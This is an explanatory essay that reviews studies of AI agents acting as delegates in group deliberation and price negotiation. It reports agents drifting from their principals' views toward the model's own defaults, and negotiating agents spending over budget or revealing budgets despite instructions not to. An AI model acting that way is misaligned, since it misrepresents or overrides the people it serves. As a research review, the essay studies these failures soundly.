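Habermolt's users had already decided they wanted an agent, so their behaviour tells us little about other people. Anthis and colleagues recruited 746 Americans through a survey platform, gave each of them an agent for one discussion, and asked how it compared with two other ways of taking part. Before that, they had run thousands of discussions between agents for simulated people to find out what makes some agents more influential than others.

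### From written rules to a budget

The simulated people were 368 personas, each a life story that a model wrote to fit an American demographic profile. In the first experiment, an agent interviewed each persona about rules for swarms of AI agents, and the agents then discussed the subject in groups of five. A separate model, the Policy Writer, redrafted the rules after every round. All of the 1,000 discussions ended as early as the design allowed.

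Before each discussion, every persona named the one rule it most wanted. Afterwards, it saw the policy its own group had written and a policy from a group in which it had no agent. The personas found their favourite rule in 90% of their own groups' policies but also in 69% of the others, so the 90% figure alone overstates how much having an agent in the group helped. They also rated how well each policy represented their perspective on a scale from 1 to 5, giving their own group's policy 4.65 on average and the other group's 3.97.

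Part of the reason is that the groups wrote much the same policy. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required a human to approve some kinds of action, while only 35 protected an agent that reports a problem. A persona that wanted human approval would have got it in almost any group. Agents also rarely have to give anything up, because an open-ended text has room for what each of them wants.

In the later experiments, the agents divided 100% of a fund among four priorities on one of six topics, so they could give more to one priority only by giving less to another. For AI and the economy, the priorities were business growth, laws that protect human work, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income.

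### How close the result comes to the wish

Suppose the tenants' committee has a repair fund to divide among the roof, the lift, the heating and the garden. The tenant wants a split of 40/30/20/10, and the committee settles on 25 for each. Anthis and colleagues would score this result by adding up the differences, halving the total and subtracting it from 100:

Similarity = 100 − ½ × (|40 − 25| + |30 − 25| + |20 − 25| + |10 − 25|) = 100 − ½ × 40 = 80

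They halve the total because it counts every misplaced point twice, once where the tenant wanted it and once where it ended up. A score of 100 means she got exactly the budget she asked for, and 0 means all the money went to things she wanted to spend nothing on.

A high score doesn't prove that her agent achieved anything. A neighbour who wanted 25 for each would score 100 even if his agent posted nothing. The researchers therefore compared each persona's wish with the budgets of other groups that had discussed the same topic without that persona's agent. Similarity averaged 68.77 for those budgets and 74.99 for the persona's own group, so having an agent in the discussion raised the average by 6.22 points. The rest of the score came from wishes that overlapped anyway.

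### Long messages, stubbornness and the last word

To find out what made some agents more effective, the researchers started 6,000 discussions, of which 5,947 remained after a model refused to talk about biological research in the other 53. They varied six things at random. Each persona told its agent how long its messages should be (from 5 to 100 words), how cooperative to be, and whether to argue with personal and emotional appeals or with structured logic. Some personas also told their agents to state the exact percentages they wanted. The speaking order varied too, as did the model each agent ran on, with five different models in each group of five agents. Because the instructions were assigned at random, the personas' own views can't explain the resulting differences in effectiveness.

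Agents gained influence when they wrote more, cooperated less, spoke later in the round or stated numbers. Whether they argued with feeling or with logic made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least, while those on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had about equal influence.

A parallel run of 6,000 discussions, in which all the agents were versions of Google's Gemini, showed the same pattern. The 6.22 points and the figures below come from this run. The entries for length and cooperativeness are calculated as if each step had the same effect across the whole range.

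| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | about 3.1 |
| Stating the persona's percentages instead of no numbers | 2.5 |
| Asking for more than the persona wants instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
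| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

None of these effects is large alone, but they are large compared with the 6.2 points people gain from having an agent at all. If the effects of length and cooperativeness add up, a terse and obliging agent would bring its principal about 3 points closer to her wish than having no agent would, while a wordy and stubborn one would bring her about 9.5 points closer. Two tenants with equally accurate agents could then differ threefold in what they gain from being represented, because only one knew to tell her agent to argue at length and concede little.

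Honest agents did fairly well compared with agents told to exaggerate. The exaggerating agents had to wait for the first draft and then overshoot. If the persona wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent was to demand 100%. Exaggerating worked better than giving no numbers. It worked less well than stating the true wish in the main run, but there was no reliable difference between the two in the Gemini run. The exaggerating agents also gave no numbers in the first round, so some of their disadvantage may come from starting late.

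These results all depend on the Policy Writer. One model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote every draft, so the results may partly reflect how that model reads a transcript. A long message gives it more material, and the fifth speaker's message is the last thing it reads before drafting. A human chair might discount an agent that goes on too long, or might give in to it. The same model also played the personas, so the experiment measures influence only among language models.

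Some inequality of influence is reasonable. A tenant who knows the building well and cares a lot about the roof has more to contribute than a neighbour who doesn't mind either way. But anyone can tell an agent to be long-winded and unyielding, and they may want to for the same reason people send tough representatives to bargain. If everybody did it, the advantage would presumably cancel out, and the discussion would be longer and more bad-tempered.

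An organiser could easily remove several of these advantages by capping message length, rotating the speaking order and asking every principal for percentages. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget that limits how many times each agent can speak but lets it choose when. Stubbornness is harder to limit. An organiser can give everyone the same model only when supplying the agents, and Habermolt, for example, lets people bring their own.

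### Three ways of taking part

Each of the 746 participants went through three processes in random order, with a different topic each time. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and used quotas to match the sample to the American population by age, gender, race and politics.

In Direct Discussion, the participant joined a group chat and argued for a budget. In Pluralistic Agents, an agent asked the participant three questions and then spoke for them in a similar chat. In Single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with personas, and worked out a budget alone.

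The agents had a narrow mandate. They were instructed to present views as the participant's and never to attribute a view the participant had not expressed. They could not accept or reject a proposal on anyone's behalf, only predict how the person might react. If someone refuted a participant's reasons, the agent could adjust its position but could not claim that the participant had changed their mind. People were therefore judging a spokesperson, and they might have felt differently about an agent with a vote. The interviewer was also instructed not to ask for percentages, which had helped in the simulations, so agents had them only if participants volunteered them.

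On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated speaking for themselves highest (Direct Discussion, 7.6), followed by having an agent (Pluralistic Agents, 6.9) and leaving everything to one model (Single AI, 6.1).

However, participants in the "direct" chat were talking to four AI agents playing personas, and some struggled to keep up with them. The comparison therefore shows how people feel about speaking to a group of chatbots themselves rather than sending a chatbot to do it. Participants split about evenly when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but the study did not include such a discussion, so they had to guess what it would be like.

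### What share of the gap?

Anthis and colleagues report that Pluralistic Agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between Single AI and Direct Discussion. That figure comes from one of their three satisfaction measures, a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, with items such as whether they would recommend it to a friend. On the questionnaire, Pluralistic Agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above Single AI, which is 68% of Direct Discussion's lead of 0.38. The percentage is different for the other two measures.

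| Measure | Agents above Single AI | Direct above Single AI | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Side-by-side comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 come from the side-by-side comparison, in which people rated all three processes together after trying them. This comparison is probably the best guide to what people would choose, and in it the share is 58%. The 82% for fairness is more impressive, because the difference in fairness ratings between having an agent and speaking in person was not statistically significant. People seem to have thought it fair to be represented by an agent but to have enjoyed it less than speaking in person.

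Better agents might not close the remaining gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't say, and adjusting for these judgements hardly changed the gap. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", which a more accurate agent wouldn't fix. Another thought the agent had been "steamrolled".

That second complaint fits a wider pattern. The researchers randomly varied how cooperative participants' agents were, and people with less cooperative agents leaned more towards being represented than speaking for themselves. In the simulations, less cooperative agents also got more of what they wanted. A company that sold delegates would therefore have two reasons to make them pushy, since its customers would be happier and would win more often. 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about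 people gaming such a system.

### What an absent person doesn't learn

A principal who sends an agent misses the arguments that might have changed her mind. Defenders of deliberation regard changing one's mind as a large part of its value, so she could still lose something even if the delegate reproduced her every decision perfectly.

Anthis and colleagues measured part of this loss. Participants divided the budget before and after each process, and their allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after Direct Discussion and 13.9 after Pluralistic Agents. The difference is statistically reliable but small. On its face, sending an agent changed people's allocations about nine-tenths as much as speaking for themselves did.

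But these people were not really absent. They had just answered questions about the topic, they followed the discussion while their agent spoke, and they stopped after each round to say how they liked it. The 13.9 points therefore don't show how much someone's view would move if they heard none of the discussion. At most, the result suggests that watching an argument changes people nearly as much as joining one. If so, an agent that sent absent people the main arguments afterwards might preserve some of the benefit, provided that they read them.

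It is also unclear how much of the change was learning. People are inconsistent even when nobody has argued with them, as Park and colleagues found with survey answers, and no group divided the budget twice with nothing in between to measure this. Participants had also just seen a finished budget, and some may have moved towards it without weighing any reasons. Their allocations also changed after Single AI, which had no discussion to follow.

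The instructions in this study allowed an agent to learn on its principal's behalf, by working out how the principal would have responded to what the agent heard. A test against a real event gives little encouragement that agents can do this. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In such a poll, a panel of citizens answers a survey, studies the issue, discusses it and answers again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used the panel's first survey to build 498 agents for each model it tested, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The agents matched neither the panel's opinions at the start nor the way those opinions changed. Debating did not reliably bring them closer to the real panel than reflecting without hearing one another did.

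The Korean agents were given only each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and a persona with so little detail predicts little even about fixed opinions. An agent given a long interview with the respondent might do better. But it would have to predict which arguments would change that person's mind, and an interview about current views contains little evidence of that.

### Reluctance before anyone has tried it

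Everyone in this experiment had agreed to take part in a study. In ordinary life people can stay away, and the mention of AI may put some of them off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested whether it does with 1,850 Germans. Each read six short descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions or flagging disruptive behaviour. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, AI did the task, and in the other three human moderators did it.

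When a human did the job, 47.4% of responses showed interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% when an AI did it. The share expecting a good-quality discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. The researchers call this the AI penalty. Among the 761 people who had firmly declined at least one AI version, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

The penalty averaged 0.30 points on a seven-point scale of willingness, but it varied with people's views of AI. It grew by 0.13 for each additional point of perceived risk from AI, and shrank among people who saw benefits in AI or thought of it as somewhat human. Similarly, Anthis and colleagues found that people who already used AI and thought well of it were more satisfied with all three processes. The German researchers warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and those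 who aren't. This could be a serious problem for delegates, because if mostly enthusiasts sent agents, a meeting of agents would mostly represent enthusiasts, even if each agent faithfully represented the person who sent it.

The German survey was about moderators, though, who affect everyone in a discussion, while a delegate works for the person who sent it. Respondents also had only a one-sentence description to judge. In the Habermas Machine study, people who had read an AI mediator's writing preferred it to a human's, so experience may reduce the reluctance, but only among people who take part.

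A newer experiment suggests that disapproval doesn't always keep people away. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain a description of a political campaign's outreach, again varying whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking. People found the chatbot less acceptable, thought it more of a threat to their freedom and thought worse of the organisation behind it, yet they were as willing to talk to it as to a human. In Britain, those who usually avoid talking about politics were relatively more open to the chatbot. This may not carry over to delegates, because talking to a chatbot is different from having one speak for you, but if it does, delegates might appeal to some of the people who would never speak at a meeting.

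People seem wary of AI delegates. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed about 1,000 people online across 69 countries in its ninth Global Dialogue. Only 9.5% would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place, though 26.6% would let one represent their arguments. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. But only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, so much of the resistance seems to be to handing over decisions at all. Participants were very online and two-thirds were under 35, and an older sample might well be even more sceptical.

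*Democracy by Algorithm*, by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, reports similar results from surveys in Britain and Japan. People were more favourable to AI that helps members of parliament than to AI that decides instead of them, and British respondents were especially opposed to the latter.

People don't always prefer the kind of AI help that serves them best. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each game. When asked which form they liked best, 44% chose an advisor that suggested moves and 19% chose a delegate that made moves for them. But only access to the delegate significantly raised groups' earnings compared with having no AI. The same model powered both, but players often changed or ignored the advisor's suggestions and fell back on the trades people usually make. That was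 a mistake in a game with fixed payoffs, but when the tenant overrules her agent about the roof, there may be no score to show which of them was right.

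## What happens to people's views when AI agents deliberate with each other?

An agent can start a discussion by stating its principal's view accurately and end it by stating a different view. Suppose the tenant's agent first opposes any charge for a new roof, then writes three rounds later that sharing the cost seems fair. If the other agents gave reasons that would have persuaded the tenant, she may have wanted this change. But the agent may also have reverted to what its model would write for anybody, and the transcript could look the same in both cases. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have varied who takes part in a discussion, what the agents can see and which model they run on.

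### Partisans who moved towards the model's own view

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposed views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Agents playing these characters then debated each other. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers privately asked every agent to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. They also added an agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", to show the model's default views.

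The third agent hardly changed its ratings, and the partisan agents moved towards it. On three topics it leaned towards the Democrats, so the Republican agents moved the most. On immigration it had no clear leaning, and the two sides met in the middle. The partisan agents shifted in the same way when the third agent was absent. Even pairs of Republican agents became more moderate as they talked. In an experiment with real people in England, by contrast, Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after talking to their own side.

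The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 2,000 answers written from a Republican point of view and repeated the debates with the same characters. All the agents shifted in the Republican direction, including the Democrats. Since only the underlying model had changed, this is good evidence that the model's prior was causing the drift.

These models are now very old, but later ones show a similar pull. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a yes or no position on a moral dilemma or news story, along with some of the relevant facts. After three rounds, each group's majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could read whose messages. Majorities picked at random would match about half the time, so the model's own answer influences the result but doesn't determine it.

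*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups of agents built on some model families finish outside the range of their starting opinions. Ordinary compromise can't explain this, because if three agents want rent increases of 3, 4 and 8 per cent and each moves towards the others, the group must end up between 3 and 8 per cent. Something besides the positions in the discussion must be influencing the agents.

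### Biases that appear only in groups

Testing each agent alone may not reveal where a group will end up. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 if not. Agents remembered only their last five games and didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Even so, every population settled on a single letter.

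No letter was better than any other, so each should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others. The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. One model's first choices were nearly even, with M picked 50.8% of the time. After two games it picked M 56.3% of the time, because it reacted differently to histories that were mirror images of each other. If an agent had failed to match twice and its latest partner had picked M, it switched to M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it switched to Q only 45% of the time. As the agents kept meeting, this small imbalance grew until the whole group used M.

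Inflexible agents that always picked the other letter could also overturn a settled choice. They had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter.

Letters carry no reasons and don't affect anyone's rent, so these percentages don't apply to a tenants' meeting. But they show that an organiser could find each delegate unbiased and still get a biased group. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies the same approach to debates, including one task that measures gender bias. The agents choose between two options, neither of which is correct, so a consistent preference for one counts as bias.

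### Scoring whether a group reasons together

People also change their minds in good discussions, so a change in agents' views doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. Flechtner therefore scores groups of agents with the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how much a group's members agree on the considerations with how much they agree on the policies.

Each pair of participants has one correlation for the considerations and one for the policies, and a negative correlation means that the two people tend to put things in opposite orders. For a whole group, the formula averages over all the pairs:

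DRI = 1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations, across all pairs)

Three tenants make three pairs.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The average difference is 0.2, so the group scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Ana and Carla agree about almost nothing, but this hardly lowers the score because they disagree about the policies roughly as much as about the reasons. Ben and Carla lower it most because they want fairly similar policies for largely unrelated reasons. A new fact about the building could easily lead them to disagree about the policies too.

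The index can be misleading when the participants are software. Five copies of one agent that all gave the same answers would agree perfectly on both lists and score 1 without discussing anything. Flechtner therefore also measures diversity, by treating each participant's answers as a point in space and averaging the distances between the points. Two participants who differ by 3 units on one question and 4 on another, and agree on the rest, are 5 units apart.

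### Polite discussions between similar agents

The main study covered 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and used 11 model set-ups, drawn from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In each run, five agents answered the survey twice. In some runs, they also discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys, with either a short prompt or a longer one that asked them to give reasons, consider other views and avoid premature consensus. The study repeated each combination five times, for a total of 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion.

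The table compares the agents with people. The figures for shared reasoning and diversity come from agents with the longer prompt.

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Diversity after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

An automated scorer rated the agents' discussions on qualities such as respect and justification, and they scored about as well as participants in a European deliberative poll. But agents can score well on respect without taking into account what others say. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on respect and justification as groups in which about half did. Agents that never saw what other agents wrote also scored at least as well.

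The agents' gain in shared reasoning was about 30% of the humans' gain, and with the short prompt it wasn't reliably above zero. It also varied by topic. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that agents do better on practical questions than on ethical ones, where deliberation matters more. That is plausible, but it is based on only 12 topics. The 95% interval was −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents' gain and 0.026 to 0.196 for the humans', so the difference between them is also uncertain.

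The gap in diversity is far larger, though the design produced much of it. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, no personal information, and randomness set to zero, so much disagreement would have been surprising. Groups that mixed models from different companies are more informative, and their diversity was only about 9.5, half the human figure. These agents had little to reconcile even before deliberating, like the Habermolt agents that wrote alike from memory.

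Like the single models in Kreia Umbelino and Veri's earlier survey, the agents had no principals, so the study is weak evidence about delegates that have interviewed someone.

### Personas built from assembly members

Flechtner's pilot study comes closer to testing this. For three of the topics, Flechtner sorted the real participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A model then described each cluster's outlook in six to eight sentences, and a second model checked the description by trying to infer the cluster's priorities from it. Each group of agents had one persona from each cluster. The study included 60 runs with two models.

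Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. But the groups' shared reasoning didn't improve. The index measuring it fell by 0.058, which could be chance. Agreement on considerations rose by 0.077 when real participants deliberated on these topics and by 0.066 when the agents did. Agreement on policies rose by 0.104 among the participants but fell by 0.008 among the agents.

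The agents moved closer together on considerations almost as much as people did, but their policy rankings did not change. Flechtner goes further than these numbers support by calling this an inversion of the human pattern, saying that people adjust their policies to fit their reasons while agents adjust their reasons to fit their policies.

The agents' instructions may explain this. Each agent's prompt included the instruction to "Adopt this viewpoint consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions." Each agent also saw its earlier answers before the final survey. An agent that followed the instruction would have good reason to keep its rankings the same, whatever it had heard.

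The personas also made the groups more divided than the assemblies they came from. On energy, the 29 participants fell into clusters of 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1, and each cluster got one agent. The one person in the smallest cluster therefore had as much of a voice as the 14 people in the largest, and 24 of the 29 participants shared two of the five agents. This may be a sensible way to air unusual opinions, but it represents an assembly poorly and makes any comparison with human convergence hard to interpret.

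The pilot shows that writing different personas isn't enough to make agents deliberate as people do, but not that agents with better information about real individuals would also fail. Two rounds is also very little deliberation compared with an assembly that meets for several days, and all the models in the main study date from 2025.

### Newer models and agents talking to themselves

Opinions still drift with newer models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, and the researchers scored its position from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour) using its answers to six survey questions. In one experiment, every persona was firmly for or against the subsidies. When these agents only answered the survey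 each round, without discussion, all of them stayed on their side.

How much discussion shifted agents' views depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 agents moved by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.26 without discussion, and 40% ended up on the opposite side. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also moved about twice as far with discussion as without it. The two camps stayed apart with Gemini 3.7 Flash and the much older GPT-4.1, so newer models don't necessarily hold their positions more firmly.

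An agent that holds firm can still misrepresent the person it speaks for. The GPT-4.1 agents in favour of subsidies moved from an average of 0.67 to 0.91, and ended up more extreme than the people they were meant to portray. A model that drifts in one setting may also be a strong advocate in another. In Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, although each agent in that study spoke for a persona it had interviewed and the groups mixed several models. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran each condition only three to five times, on two economic issues, so their ranking of models may not hold elsewhere.

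*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a Korean study, tested whether the agents in a debate were influencing one another at all. It put six agents in a group, three on each side of a policy question, and had them debate for three rounds. With GPT-6 Sol, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, depending on the question. The study then repeated the exercise with each agent seeing only its own earlier messages. In five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as when the agents could read each other's messages, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on what other agents said.

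This seems to conflict with the electric car study, where committed agents changed sides only when they were not alone. The results probably differ because the electric car personas stated which side each agent supported. The Korean agents also had detailed personas, but the researchers measured their positions in a private survey and never told them their answers. When the researchers added a line to the first prompt stating the agent's side, hardly any GPT-6 Sol agents switched, and fewer agents switched in every other model too. When the electric car researchers used a mixed panel without such firm commitments, Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion as with it.

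Another test shows how heavily agents rely on their own words. The researchers gave agents an argument against their current position and changed only the label identifying its source. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own previous message, 81% to 93% switched sides. In five of the six models, agents were least likely to switch when the label named another participant. This is rather worrying for a delegate, because one careless sentence early in a meeting could shape everything it writes afterwards.

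The simplest protection is to write the tenant's position into her agent's mandate and repeat it when the discussion starts. But an agent that never changes its position can't respond to a good argument. Anthis and colleagues' rule seems a better compromise. It let agents adjust a position when someone refuted the reasons for it, but didn't let them claim that the principal had changed her mind. To follow that rule, the agent still needs a record of the tenant's reasons as well as her conclusion.

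### Reasons that disappear from the discussion

Telling an agent to be stubborn preserves its position but may not preserve the reasons for it. In *Belief Engine* (2026), two agents debated whether voting should be compulsory. When both were stubborn, the distance between them shrank by only about a quarter as much as when both were open-minded. Wan and colleagues also found that stubborn agents kept more of their disagreement but mentioned hardly any more of the relevant facts.

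To measure this, the researchers broke each case into short factual statements, marked as important those that could change someone's judgement, and distributed them among the agents. They checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages after each round. In the worst case, 72% of the important facts had disappeared after three rounds. Some of that loss occurs because agents, like people, tend not to repeat themselves. But in news discussions where every GPT-4.1 agent could read all the others, 68% of the important facts disappeared, compared with 19% when the agents wrote three rounds without reading one another. The facts that survived tended to be more general.

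If the tenant's agent behaved like this, it might still oppose the rent increase at the end of the meeting, but the broken lift might no longer be part of the discussion. Her neighbours would know that she objected but not why, so they could not offer to fix the lift in return for her support. Mixing models from different companies helped somewhat. After three rounds, mixed groups retained 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for groups that used different versions of GPT.

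### Rehearsing a deliberation

Some scholars of deliberation nevertheless see uses for discussions between simulated people. Citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive, and most decisions will never get one. A simulation takes minutes, so a town council or school that could never afford an assembly could at least see an issue argued from several sides. A trainee facilitator could interrupt a simulated argument, see how participants respond, and try again. In a new pandemic, a health official could generate a debate about travel bans and quarantine, then send the affected communities a summary and ask for comments within three days.

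These proponents want simulations to prepare for human deliberation, not replace it. They accept that people who never take part won't gain the knowledge or trust in politics that deliberation can bring, and that simulated speech may reproduce stereotypes. They also want anyone who runs a simulation to disclose the model, the prompts and the number of runs, since an official could otherwise run it ten times and publish only the most convenient result.

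Drift matters much less for some of these purposes than for others. A trainee facilitator needs participants who interrupt and misunderstand, and it matters little whether their final views match those of real people. Agents as polite as Flechtner's might be poor practice. The health official needs to know which objections to expect and from whom. Simulations look more promising for predicting the objections than for predicting who will raise them. In the Korean debates, agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave as the discussion went on, and most gave reasons for both sides.

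The GPT-6 Sol personas were poor at predicting who would object. When real surveys showed one demographic group favouring a policy more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Personas within a group were also far too alike. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers to survey questions 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way. An official who relied on the simulation to decide which communities to consult could easily leave out the ones most opposed to the plan.

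## What happens when delegates negotiate?

A principal's loss is easier to establish when an agent bargains over a price than when it drifts in a discussion, because the loss is a sum of money. Suppose the tenant wants to buy a neighbour's second-hand dehumidifier, and both leave the haggling to agents. The neighbour would accept £60 or more, and the tenant would pay up to £100. These limits are their reservation prices, beyond which each would rather have no deal. The £40 between them is the bargaining surplus, the total the two gain if the sale goes through.

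The tenant's agent settles at £90. This obeys its mandate, because £90 is below her limit, but she gets only £10 of the surplus and the neighbour gets £30. At £70, she would have got £30 and the neighbour £10. She would do worse if the agent paid £110, which is more than the machine is worth to her. If the agent haggled for so long that the neighbour gave up, neither of them would gain anything.

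### Agents that broke their limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell 50 real products from a list of vehicles, electronic devices and homes. Every model bargained with every other, as buyer and as seller, for up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's knew the wholesale cost. The researchers gave each buyer one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could benefit both sides, so the right result was no deal.

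Depending on the model, buyers' agents went over budget between 0.4% and 11.8% of the time, and sellers' agents sold below cost between 0.3% and 7.9% of the time. Older and smaller models were generally the worst. Agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, so overspending affected the principals with the least money. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900.

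Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Sellers' agents often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers' agents told them, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The sellers' agents then moved their offers towards that figure.

Ordinary software can prevent the first kind of error by checking each price against the limit before the agent accepts it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, recommend such a check for weaker models. They ran 9,840 negotiations between suppliers and buyers, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. With the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% with the middle tier and zero with the strongest models. But this check would still allow the £90 price for the dehumidifier.

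### Settling too soon

Zhu, Sun and colleagues told every buyer's agent to get the lowest price it could, yet agents with bigger budgets won smaller discounts. The gap between the largest and smallest average discounts was nearly nine percentage points. This may partly be because a buyer who can't afford more than the seller's cost can only agree to a low price. But the agents also tended to accept an offer once it fell below their budget. The tenant might therefore do better to give her agent a target of £70 as well as a limit of £100.

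Agents can also stop looking too early. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. An order is worth twice the average price of the items if it provides everything the customer asked for, and nothing otherwise. A customer who pays $18 for a meal that costs $20 on average therefore gains $22, but she loses the $18 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she wanted.

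The best models came close to the highest possible total gain when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Raising the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

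Agents also took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing, so the figure is stronger evidence that agents favor the first offer than that customers are worse off as a result. Bansal and colleagues worry that in a real market, businesses would gain more by replying quickly than by improving their prices.

When a negotiation covers several issues, an agent can gain by conceding what matters little to its principal in return for something that matters more. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use this to get better terms. Opening offers influenced the final deals more than the parties' priorities did. A tenant's agent, for example, might realise that the landlord badly wants a two-year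 lease and offer him one without asking for a lower rent in exchange.

Even so, *PieArena* (2026), a test based on business-school negotiation cases, reports that the best agents perform at the level of MBA students. A principal with such an agent may still have difficulty, because the other side may have one too.

### What a better model is worth

To estimate the cost of having the weaker agent, Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that seven pairs of models had all completed. In their baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, negotiated for both sides. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must account for most of these differences. No real buyer or seller took part in this study or in Microsoft's, so nobody could have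 noticed a bad deal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then traded without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

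Anthropic had run four versions of the market at once, and only one counted. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

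The two effects almost cancel out: these estimates imply that the price would rise by only 23 cents if both the buyer and the seller switched from Haiku to Opus. A better model helps mainly when the other side lacks one, so both sides have a reason to pay for the upgrade even though prices would barely change if both did.

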